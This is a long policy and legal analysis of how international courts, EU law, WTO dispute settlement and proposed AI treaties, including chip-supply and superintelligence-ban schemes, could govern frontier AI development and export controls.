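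The Assembly adopted the request for the climate opinion by consensus in 2023, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*. But a request can pass without consensus. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* covers the Assembly's 1994 request about the threat or use of nuclear weapons, which passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The Court's 1996 answer was less helpful to the states that wanted it, because it found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful but could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. Governments that call AI vital to their survival would urge the Court to make a similar reservation.

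No government appears to have proposed an advisory opinion on states' duties over frontier AI. The UN General Assembly came closest with its 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI but does not refer any question to the International Court of Justice.

The safest question would probably be a narrow one about what a state must do to prevent AI development on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. If asked whether training frontier models is lawful, the Court might answer that no rule forbids it, and developers could cite that answer for years. The narrow question carries a similar but smaller risk, since the judges might decide that the duty of prevention doesn't extend to software.

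Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry "legal authority and moral weight", according to Global Issues' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court's opinion* (2023). They can also lead to further diplomacy. In May 2026 a large group of states, including the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore, sponsored a draft resolution to follow up the International Court of Justice's climate opinion (UN General Assembly, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2026). An opinion on AI could give campaigners in a country with weak rules an argument to use in its parliament and courts.

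### How EU law overrides national AI rules

A member state accepts the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice of the European Union by joining the EU, and cannot withdraw from a case it expects to lose. The Court has held since 1964 that EU law prevails over national law, and since 1978 that a national judge must disregard a conflicting national law without waiting for parliament to repeal it. A developer fined under an Italian AI law can therefore argue in an ordinary Italian court that the law conflicts with EU law, and that court can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

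If the European Commission sues a member state and the state ignores the judgment, the EU Court of Justice can fine the state. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for ignoring a ruling on asylum.

The AI Act contains substantial limits on national AI rules that the Court can enforce. The Act aims partly to prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it allows them to, and the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under it. If France required its own evaluation before a frontier model could go on sale, that would almost certainly conflict with EU law. EU law largely prevents France from imposing a stricter release duty than its neighbours have, even though WTO law might allow it.

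A French training licence would be a closer case. The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a system or model reaches the market, so France could argue that training remains a national matter. The Commission would answer that the Act is meant to prevent national restrictions on development, and that a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computation threshold, which can happen before training ends. If France won that argument, it would still have to justify the licence under EU free movement rules, probably on public security grounds. The Commission seems more likely to win on commercial models than on purely experimental ones.

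Italy was the first member state to test how far a broad national law can go under the AI Act. EU countries must send draft technical rules, including rules on online services, to the Commission and wait before adopting them. In November 2024 the Commission replied to Italy's AI bill with a *detailed opinion*, a formal warning that a draft may obstruct the internal market. It asked for changes where the bill departed from the AI Act, for example in its limits on how professionals could use AI. Italy adopted the law in September 2025 with a clause stating that the law adds no obligations beyond those in the Act for AI systems or general-purpose models.

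The clause is good evidence that EU law constrained the Italian legislature, although lawmakers may have had other reasons to avoid duplicating the Act. The opinion could not annul any part of the law, but it had force because the Commission could have taken Italy to court over the final text, and because Italian judges would have had to disregard any part that conflicted with the Act. Ignoring the procedure would also have been risky, because the Court held in a 1996 case about Belgian burglar alarms that a state cannot enforce a technical rule against a company if the state failed to notify the rule first. No court case over Italy's AI law appears to have followed.

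EU law also partly governs export licences. The Union has exclusive power over trade policy, but its regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security or human rights. In *Werner* (1995), a case about Germany's refusal to license the export of an industrial oven to Libya, the Court held that an export restriction remains part of trade policy even when its aim is security, but it gave Germany considerable discretion. The Netherlands can therefore control exports of chipmaking machines, as it does, but an exporter could ask a Dutch court whether a refusal was consistent with EU law.

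National security limits the Court's power more than any other defence. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Court has held, in cases about telephone and internet data, that a government does not escape EU law merely by citing national security. France could probably build a military model under whatever conditions it chose, but it would have much more trouble using national security to justify licensing commercial laboratories.

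Developers, including American ones, can also use the Court against the EU's own rules. A company that the Commission fines under the AI Act may ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce the fine, and it may challenge a decision that its model poses a systemic risk.

Complying with EU law may not protect a member state from claims under its investment treaties. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a Cybersecurity Act that would let it exclude "high risk suppliers" of communications technology from European markets. In a legal opinion, *Legal Consequences of a Conflict between European Law and Member States*, Schreuer (2026) concludes that if such an exclusion breached a member state's investment treaty with China, the state would remain bound by the treaty and could not plead EU law as an excuse, according to EU Reporter. An EU rule that excluded Chinese AI models could have the same effect.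 Sweden, for example, would have to enforce the rule or face the Court of Justice, but might have to compensate a Chinese investor if it enforced it.

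## Treaties written for AI

Most of the courts and tribunals considered so far apply rules written for other subjects. A treaty on AI could require states to license large training runs, for example, and create a body to judge whether they comply. The only general AI treaty that governments have concluded has no such body. Researchers have proposed treaties with inspectors and sanctions, but no government has adopted any of them.

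### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures on matters such as transparency, privacy, equality and reliability, and give people a remedy if an AI system violates their rights. They must also ensure that AI systems undergo repeated risk assessments. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself.

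These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, including most frontier developers, a party may apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

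The convention therefore barely applies to three of the four test measures, because training mostly falls under the research exemption and governments justify the two export licences on security grounds. It does cover the release duty, but parties may protect people more than the convention requires, so a strict release duty would not breach it.

A party reports to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties that disagree about the convention must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the conference can help. If Norway thought Britain supervised a London laboratory too weakly, for example, it could raise the matter at the conference, but nobody could rule on it unless Britain agreed to arbitration. A party can leave the convention on about three months' notice.

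The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, and China has not signed, so the convention binds neither.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, and neither institution can rule on a dispute. Nor can the dialogue that the United States and China agreed to hold in 2026. The scientific panel might still affect a future case. If it agreed on how dangerous frontier models are, a court would have some shared evidence to use, like the evidence the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provided in the climate case.

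### Three proposals with sanctions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation meets a minimum standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries without adequate safeguards could not import the most advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest, with a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction.

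| | Certification regime | Secure Chips Agreement | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | National regulators check companies; the organisation checks countries | An international agency, perhaps eventually on site | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors in data centres |
| Who decides on a breach | The organisation, by refusing a certificate | Participating states, relying on the agency's monitoring | A council of the United States and China, by consensus |
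| Sanction | Import bans, and optionally a ban on chip exports | No advanced chips | Loss of chips, economic sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of the certificate and the trade that depends on it | Loss of new chips | 12 months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters |

Under the certification regime, national regulators rather than the international organisation would deal with developers, which would reduce the risk that foreign inspectors steal a laboratory's secrets. But the organisation could monitor companies directly for countries that lacked the staff to do so.

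Each participating country would write the trade bans into its own law, and Trager and colleagues suggest eventually making this a condition of certification. Governments normally have to act together to impose sanctions, and each is tempted to leave the cost to the others. Under these laws, the bans would start automatically when a country lost its certificate, and the participating countries would have to act together to stop them.

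The main gap is military AI, which the proposal excludes on the grounds that arms control would probably be slower and harder. A government that wanted to avoid the standards could put a civilian laboratory under its defence ministry. This would hurt a company with millions of customers more than one that mainly wanted to train a powerful model.

The Secure Chips Agreement would need far fewer participants because few places produce advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He models the agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that have not accepted international safeguards. A country that was denied chips could regain access by complying. If a country left the agreement, it could not rely on its stockpile for long, because new generations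 of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

The agreement could also restrain the countries that control the chips. Under its current export rules, the United States can cut off a country without explaining what that country would have to do to be trusted. Under Belfield's scheme, a country that met the safeguards could buy chips in large quantities. Scher and colleagues would likewise presume approval for chip sales between parties to their treaty. If Brazil joined either treaty and met its conditions, the United States would find it harder to justify refusing chips to a Brazilian hospital.

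### Stopping superintelligence

The superintelligence treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two governments would therefore jointly license the training of large models.

To enforce these limits, the treaty would confine large groups of chips to monitored facilities. Groups outside them could have at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, these chips would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so nobody could easily train a banned model on them in secret. However, they could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week, so the treaty would be much worse at catching smaller runs that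 went ahead without approval.

If one party suspected another of a breach, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". These include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

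Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The council could therefore rule against other countries but not, in practice, against the two that build the frontier models. To compensate, Scher and colleagues would let each of the two run its own verification effort and use its intelligence agencies to watch the other. That might deter cheating because each would fear the other's response, but such deterrence can work without a treaty body.

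The provision on force is also legally doubtful. The draft says the right of self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some states accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is at most an early step towards a danger whose timing nobody knows. Parties to the treaty could promise not to retaliate against one another for pre-emptive strikes, but they could not remove a non-party's protection under the Charter.

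Leaving the treaty would be unusually hard. A party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during the 12-month notice period. The paper acknowledges that this goes beyond anything readily found in earlier treaties. It also notes that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A government determined to leave the AI treaty might keep its chips too, and the other parties would then have to choose between sanctions and force.

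### The ozone treaty's trade bans

The best-known model for trade sanctions against countries outside a treaty is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Starting in 1990, it required parties to stop importing the main substances from non-parties. An amendment then banned exports to non-parties from 1993. The parties also agreed to ban imports from non-parties of listed products containing the substances, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Most countries therefore had to join to keep trading in these goods with the treaty's members.

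Article 4 exempts a non-party from the trade ban if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has supplied the required data. The ban therefore depends on what a country does about the ozone layer, not only on whether it has joined the treaty.

The parties also considered banning products made with the substances but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with an ozone-depleting solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, since a customs officer cannot see how a manufacturer cleaned a circuit board. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack would require certified countries to ban imports of goods that "integrate" AI systems from uncertified countries. Banning a robot that contains such a system would be like banning a refrigerator that contains ozone-depleting substances. If the ban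 extended to any good with such AI in its supply chain, as the full report proposes, it would also cover a chair designed with a chatbot from an uncertified country, which is much closer to the ban the ozone parties decided was not feasible.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and no country has brought a WTO challenge to Article 4, which bans trade in controlled substances with non-parties. The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the bans were lawful, because there were soon few non-parties left to complain. An AI treaty would need to survive a longer period with important countries outside it.

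### A complaint from a country outside the treaty

Suppose the main chip producers adopt the Secure Chips Agreement and refuse chips to the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries that Belfield expects might object. The UAE belongs to the WTO but, in this example, has not joined the agreement. Its complaint would resemble China's case against American chip controls, and the refusal would probably breach Articles I and XI of GATT. The agreement would not excuse either breach, because states cannot reduce another state's rights by agreeing among themselves.

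The security exception would be an awkward defence because its military supply clause concerns goods that end up with armed forces, whereas this sanction depends on the quality of a country's AI regulation. The exporters would do better with the general exception for life and health. They could argue that weak regulation abroad endangers people everywhere, and that a ban by all the main producers works better than a ban by one country.

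The Emirates would then propose a less restrictive alternative, and could take one from Belfield's own paper. He suggests that countries barred from buying ordinary chips could be sold chips designed so that users cannot connect them into the large clusters needed for frontier training. The exporters could reply by citing Scher and colleagues, who think current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has weaknesses that owners could exploit. That is a good answer for now, but a complete ban would be much harder to defend if secure versions of these chips became available.

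The exporters would also have to show that they did not discriminate arbitrarily. The closest precedent is *US – Shrimp*, a dispute about an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The United States lost in 1998 because it required other countries to adopt essentially its own regulatory programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes and made serious efforts to negotiate with the complainants. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban, even though the negotiations had not yet produced a treaty.

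This precedent suggests that a government may sometimes use access to its market to influence regulation abroad. But the United States relied on an exception for conserving natural resources, which does not require a measure to be "necessary", and an AI treaty would probably have to meet that stricter test. Its members could still copy the changes that made the shrimp ban legal by offering membership to every country and accepting different regulations that work equally well.

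The certification regime could meet these conditions if the organisation were willing to assess non-members. The superintelligence treaty would have more trouble, because it denies chips to non-parties however strict their laws are. There is a good reason for this, since non-parties have not accepted the treaty's inspectors. But under the proposal, Taiwan, whose diplomatic status makes joining difficult, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement. Offering the same arrangement to every non-party would greatly strengthen the defence at the WTO.

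The broad import ban looks weakest. Chairs that an Emirati firm designed with an uncertified model, for example, would endanger nobody. To ban them, the importing country would have to argue that the ban puts pressure on the Emirates to regulate the model, and that no narrower ban would be enough. A panel would probably ask why the importing country could not ban only access to the model and products that contain it.

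A sanction on services would be legally safer. Scher and colleagues mention that parties could bar non-parties from renting chips or using hosted models. As with the model access licence, the excluded customers would have little protection under GATS.

### How to protect the sanctions

Negotiators could include a clause saying that the AI treaty prevails over trade agreements. The 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement had a similar clause, which gave priority to trade obligations under the Montreal Protocol and some other environmental treaties. Such a clause works only among countries that have accepted it. Even then, a WTO panel might not apply it, since panels rule on claims under WTO agreements. In a 2015 dispute between Guatemala and Peru, the Appellate Body refused to let a bilateral trade agreement alter the two countries' WTO obligations. An explicit promise not to bring a WTO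 complaint about the treaty's sanctions would be safer, but it would not bind a country that had not made it, such as the Emirates.

A WTO waiver would also protect the sanctions against outsiders. In exceptional circumstances, members can suspend a WTO duty if three-quarters of them agree, the same threshold as for an authoritative interpretation. They did this in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. The waiver covered the most-favoured-nation rule and the ban on trade restrictions, and members have extended it several times.

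An AI waiver would be harder to get than the diamond waiver, because few countries depended on selling uncertified diamonds, while many want advanced chips. If members voted, 42 could block the waiver by refusing to support it. A waiver also needs an end date and yearly reviews, so countries outside the AI treaty would have regular chances to demand better terms. A waiver would have much better prospects if the United States and China both belonged to the treaty, but Belfield thinks the treaty would probably exclude China.

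The UN Security Council could also order all states to withhold chips from a country. Paragraph (c) of GATT's security exception would then protect the states that obeyed. The order could bind even countries outside the AI treaty, and duties under the UN Charter prevail over those in other treaties. But each permanent member has a veto, so Russia, France or Britain could block the order even if Washington and Beijing agreed. A recommendation from the Council would give exporters much weaker protection than an order.

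### Why states might accept such a body

The best argument for a treaty is that a training licence in one country may achieve little by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up with American developers in about six months. A government willing to accept strict limits if its rivals do too needs a way to check that they comply. Trade law does not provide one, because it limits how strictly states may regulate trade but does not require them to regulate AI.

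A treaty could also help a country defend its own release duty at the WTO. If the treaty body agreed on tests for dangerous capabilities, a country that used them for AI products covered by the TBT Agreement might have its rule presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The body would have to be open to all WTO members. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if necessary, but for the presumption to apply, that group would have to let other countries join without its permission.

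The most serious technical objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Chips are expensive and easier to count than software, but the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model may fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a model that now needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, too few to require approval under the treaty. They would therefore also restrict research. They propose interviews, whistleblower protection and embedded auditors to enforce the restrictions, but acknowledge that a small group using ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. Without the research restrictions, a treaty that counted only chips might delay dangerous models by several years but would become steadily less effective.

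Getting states to consent is a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Belfield doubts that the United States and China would join the same agency, because of their rivalry, the chip controls and American fears of espionage. A group of American allies would be easier to form, but it could not judge China's training rules. China would also have reason to regard it as another chip embargo.

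Governments would also lose some control over security policy. Inspectors might want to enter military or intelligence data centres, though the superintelligence draft allows less intrusive methods there. Smaller countries would give up more, because the draft lets the council's members, at first only the United States and China, amend the treaty for everyone by consensus. A country that had joined to keep its data centres could later face a lower training limit that it had never accepted. It could leave only by giving up the data centres' chips.

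## What follows a ruling, and pressure without one

A government that wins a WTO case over an AI rule still has to take several more steps to get the rule changed, and the losing government can now stop the process before most of those steps happen. A government with enough economic power can threaten tariffs instead of bringing a case.

### From complaint to remedy

The WTO's agreement on disputes sets a time limit or target for each stage of a dispute. The table compares these with two cases the United States lost. South Korea brought DS464 over duties on washing machines, and China brought DS623 over tax credits for clean energy. The limits for panels and appeals are taken from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, which quotes the agreement.

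| Stage | Limit or target | DS464 (begun 2013) | DS623 (begun 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations, until a panel starts | At least 60 days | 146 days | 181 days |
| Panel, until its report is public | 9 months | 779 days | 494 days |
| Adoption or appeal | 60 days | 39 days | 24 days |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | 141 days | Endless, because there are no judges |
| Compliance | A "reasonable period", normally up to 15 months | 15 months | Not reached |

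The Cato Institute (2019) calculated that DS464 took more than four years from the first request to the end of the compliance period. That was slow even by WTO standards. The WTO's twentieth-anniversary brochure put the usual panel stage at about 14 months.

Even the agreement's faster track for urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods, would have been too slow for the 18-day directive of June 2026, because a government using it must still wait 20 days before asking for a panel. A government cut off from a model that would be out of date within months could argue that its case was urgent. A panel also cannot order a government to suspend a measure while the case is running.

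Developers also replace models faster than panels decide cases. Between September 2024 and January 2026, while the DS623 case was before its panel, Anthropic released three versions of Opus, its largest model at the time. A ruling on access to one named model would probably come after most customers had moved to a newer one.

The timetable is less of a problem for rules that outlast a model. The American chip controls have been in force since October 2022, nearly as long as DS464 took from start to finish. A WTO case could have finished in that time, although the United States has changed the controls so often that China has had to revise its complaint three times.

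### Nothing for past losses

WTO remedies apply only to the future. If a member removes an unlawful measure by the end of the compliance period, it owes nothing for the harm the measure has already done. If it keeps the measure, the complaining member may retaliate, but only in proportion to the harm the measure does after that date.

Suppose the United States refuses to license chips to a Brazilian cloud company in January 2027, and the company loses $10 million a year. WTO members adopt a report in Brazil's favor in January 2029, and the United States gets 15 months to comply. If it lifts the restriction on the last day, the company has lost $32.5 million and Brazil gets no compensation. The company's American competitors keep any customers they have gained.

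Three years of unlawful restriction without penalty may be enough for a government that wants a temporary lead in AI. An investment tribunal could award money for past losses, but the Brazilian company would have no investment in the United States to sue over.

There have been occasional exceptions. In 2000 a panel told an Australian car-leather company to repay an unlawful subsidy, but many governments objected and later panels did not follow its ruling. In a dispute over bars and shops that played music without paying for it, the United States agreed to pay $3.3 million to a fund for European musicians. The payment was to settle three years of continuing harm, and no panel had ordered it.

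### Appeals into the void

A WTO panel report can be enforced only after members adopt it, which they do almost automatically if nobody appeals. An appeal postpones adoption until the Appellate Body rules. Because all of the Appellate Body's seats are vacant, an appeal now blocks adoption indefinitely, and the winner cannot seek compliance or permission to retaliate.

The head of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 appeals into the void by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Four came in the previous year, which also saw three resolutions and three settlements. Losing governments do not always appeal. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) catalogues the appeals governments chose not to make between 2020 and 2022, as well as those they sent into the void. Members adopted five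 panel reports without an appeal in the two years to March 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

The United States says it refuses to appoint judges because the old Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. At the November 2026 meeting, it said it had previously listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO. Some of these complaints have support among trade lawyers, but they would be a reason to reform appeals, not to let a government escape a panel report by lodging an appeal that nobody can hear.

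The WTO dispute DS623 shows how easy this escape is. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used enough American material, including 100 per cent American steel and iron for some parts. China requested consultations in March 2024. On 30 January 2026 the panel ruled that the bonus broke GATT's national treatment rule and the WTO's ban on subsidies that require domestic content. The United States did not contest the breaches, as Naidu (2026) points out in *Into the Void*, an analysis for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

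The United States' only defence was that the credits protected public morals against unfair Chinese competition. The panel found that ministers and senators had promoted the law on economic rather than moral grounds. Projects that used foreign steel also still received the basic credit, which made little sense if buying such steel was immoral. The United States appealed in late February, and the case stopped there.

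Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought that defences based on health or natural resources would have been more plausible. Naidu concludes that the quality of a legal defence matters less to a government that can always appeal to a WTO Appellate Body with no members to hear the case. That seems right, though Tucker thought the Trump administration did not want to defend a climate law it was trying to repeal.

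The reasoning in DS623 could matter for AI even if the report never binds anyone. China gave the panel evidence of other American industrial policies, including executive orders on AI "dominance" and the law that subsidises chip factories. The panel thought this evidence cast doubt on the claim that Americans had a general moral objection to non-market behaviour. If a government tells voters that an AI rule will help it win a race, a panel is likely to weigh those statements against the government's claim that the rule protects the public.

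During the case, Congress ended one part of the American law, a tax credit for electric vehicles, and China withdrew its claims about that credit in October 2025. The new majority in Congress opposed the policy anyway, so the change is poor evidence that the WTO case had any effect.

Two disputes over raw materials suggest how much the loss of a working Appellate Body matters for export controls. China lost the *Rare Earths* case in 2014, when the Appellate Body still worked, and dropped its export quotas the next year. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020, and in 2022 a panel found that the ban broke GATT Article XI, as China's quotas had. Indonesia appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer worked, and kept the ban. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026) records that the EU had repeatedly offered to settle the appeal by arbitration.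 Indonesia declined. Two cases prove little, and nickel matters more to Indonesia than rare earth quotas did to China. Even so, a government that lost a case over chips today would be much closer to Indonesia's position than to China's in 2014.

The EU has also appealed to the WTO's non-functional Appellate Body. In October 2025, the EU lost part of a case about duties on Indonesian steel, and both sides appealed the next month (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU says it would have preferred arbitration, but Indonesia would not agree to it.

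Some governments have prepared to retaliate anyway. A 2021 EU regulation lets the EU raise tariffs or restrict services when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, and Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. If Brazil won a panel ruling against the American chip licence, it could retaliate under its own law. The United States would call this unlawful, since WTO members had not authorised it, and could respond with larger tariffs.

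The WTO's dispute system looks unlikely to be repaired soon. The ministerial conference of March 2026 ended without even a work programme on WTO reform (Borlini 2026, *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*). In October members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear them. But according to the Third World Network, the United States had said in the spring that it did not think a reformed system was viable, and had hinted that it would rather settle disputes bilaterally.

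### An appeal court for volunteers

In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). If a dispute between two participants is appealed, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear it. Both sides agree in advance to treat the result as binding. Cambodia's decision to join brought the MPIA to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 countries.

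China belongs to the arrangement, but the United States does not. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Singapore and Malaysia. It does not list India, or South Korea and Taiwan, which make many of the world's most advanced chips. Whether a dispute over an AI rule can lead to a binding WTO ruling therefore depends on which two governments are involved.

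| Possible complaint | Are both in the MPIA? | What happens if the loser appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil against the US chip export licence | No | The report goes into the void |
| United States against a Chinese model access licence | No | The report goes into the void |
| South Korea against a Chinese model access licence | No | The report goes into the void |
| Japan or Singapore against a Chinese model access licence | Yes | Arbitrators give a binding ruling |
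| China against the EU's release duty | Yes | Arbitrators give a binding ruling |
| China against Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking machines | Yes | Arbitrators give a binding ruling |

The last row may be the most important. China cannot get a binding ruling against American chip controls, but it could get one against the Netherlands or Japan, the two American allies that make essential chipmaking equipment. They would have to rely on the security exception, and they could not block an adverse decision by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. China may choose not to bring a case, to protect its own controls on minerals. The United States could not easily protect either ally from such a case, except by persuading it to leave the arrangement.

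The arrangement has decided only two appeals so far. In the second, in 2025, arbitrators ruled partly against China over court orders that stopped companies from suing about telecoms patents abroad. The case is encouraging evidence that China will take part in a dispute it may lose, but not strong evidence that it would obey a ruling on a frontier model it considered vital to its security. The WTO's director-general argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure of success, because members join to promise not to appeal into the void. That is a fair point, since the promise may lead governments to settle or comply without an appeal.

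### Do losing governments comply?

WTO officials have often said that losing governments comply in about 90 per cent of cases. Members made 631 requests for consultations between 1995 and 2024, and these led to 297 panel reports, according to WITA (2026), an American association for the study of trade. The other disputes ended earlier, stalled or were still under way. Very few winning governments have retaliated. Defenders of the system argue that governments usually comply even without the threat of force, because they want others to comply with rulings in their favour. The United States has that motive, since it has brought 124 complaints, more than any other member.

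This reply is persuasive for the period before 2019, and the *Rare Earths* case shows that it can hold even for a large country and a strategic material. But the 90 per cent figure has three weaknesses as a guide to frontier AI. It counts governments that complied years late. Most of the cases behind it were about duties, subsidies or labels, which a government can often change without giving up anything it considers vital. The figure also covers only adopted reports. A government that appeals into the void is never obliged to comply, so the figure can stay high while more governments ignore panel rulings.

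Cases in the other 10 per cent can stay open for decades. In 2000 the United States lost a dispute over music in bars and shops, and it has still not changed the law. Its latest status report to WTO members, in June 2026, was addendum number 246, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). At the February meeting the United States also reported on three other cases it had lost, according to a WTO summary reprinted in SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). One was DS464, the washing machine dispute that began in 2013. The EU files similar reports on a case about genetically modified crops that it lost in 2006.

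Antigua's victory over the United States in the online gambling case shows that a large country may not comply when a small one wins a ruling against it. The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and a later panel found that it had not. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put the harm at $500,000. In December 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million a year.

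The arbitrators reached this figure by estimating how much Antigua would have earned if the United States had complied. The United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races to Antiguan companies, so most of the arbitrators counted only the earnings lost from that betting. In a case about chips, this method would greatly favour the defending government. If the United States could lawfully refuse half of Brazil's orders on security grounds, arbitrators would probably leave those orders out of Brazil's losses.

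Antigua also had no good way to retaliate, because it imports most of what it needs and higher tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antiguans. The arbitrators let it *cross-retaliate*, which means retaliating under a different WTO agreement from the one the losing country broke. Antigua could stop protecting American copyrights and other intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. WTO members gave final permission in January 2013, and Antigua's government planned a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners. American officials called this government-authorised piracy and warned that it would damage the chances of a settlement.

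The website does not appear to have opened, and the two countries had not settled when Antigua complained again in 2018. Meanwhile, the United States announced it would withdraw its gambling promise from its schedule, and in return gave the EU, Japan, Canada and others new commitments on services such as storage and testing. Twenty-one million dollars a year since January 2013 comes to roughly $290 million, which is a large sum for Antigua but trivial for the United States.

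A country that had lost access to an American model could use cross-retaliation to stop protecting the developer's trade secrets, but this would not give it the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and a WTO decision cannot make it hand them over. The threat of cross-retaliation would work better against software that people in the country already have, such as office programs.

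Retaliation is more useful to a middle-sized country with something to bargain over. Indonesia won part of a case against EU rules on palm oil biofuel, thought the EU had not complied, and asked to retaliate. In June 2026 the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration over retaliation until it was decided whether the EU had complied. They also allowed for appeal arbitration if that question led to a new case. Indonesia had refused such arbitration in the nickel case, which it lost.

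### Questions in committee

A government that objects to another government's draft rule can raise it in a WTO committee within months, without filing a legal brief or getting the other government's consent. In June 2026, China objected to the EU's proposed Cybersecurity Act in the Council for Trade in Services. The draft would let the EU identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" and restrict suppliers from those countries in 18 sectors.

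Kanth (2026) reports in *China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act, alleging protectionism* that China argued the draft would break EU promises on market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment. China pointed out that the EU had made commitments on data processing, databases and software services, with reservations by Malta, Slovakia, Cyprus and Poland. It also objected to the concept of "non-technical risks", under which a supplier could count as dangerous because of where it comes from rather than a fault in its product. China asked the EU to delete or substantially revise these concepts.

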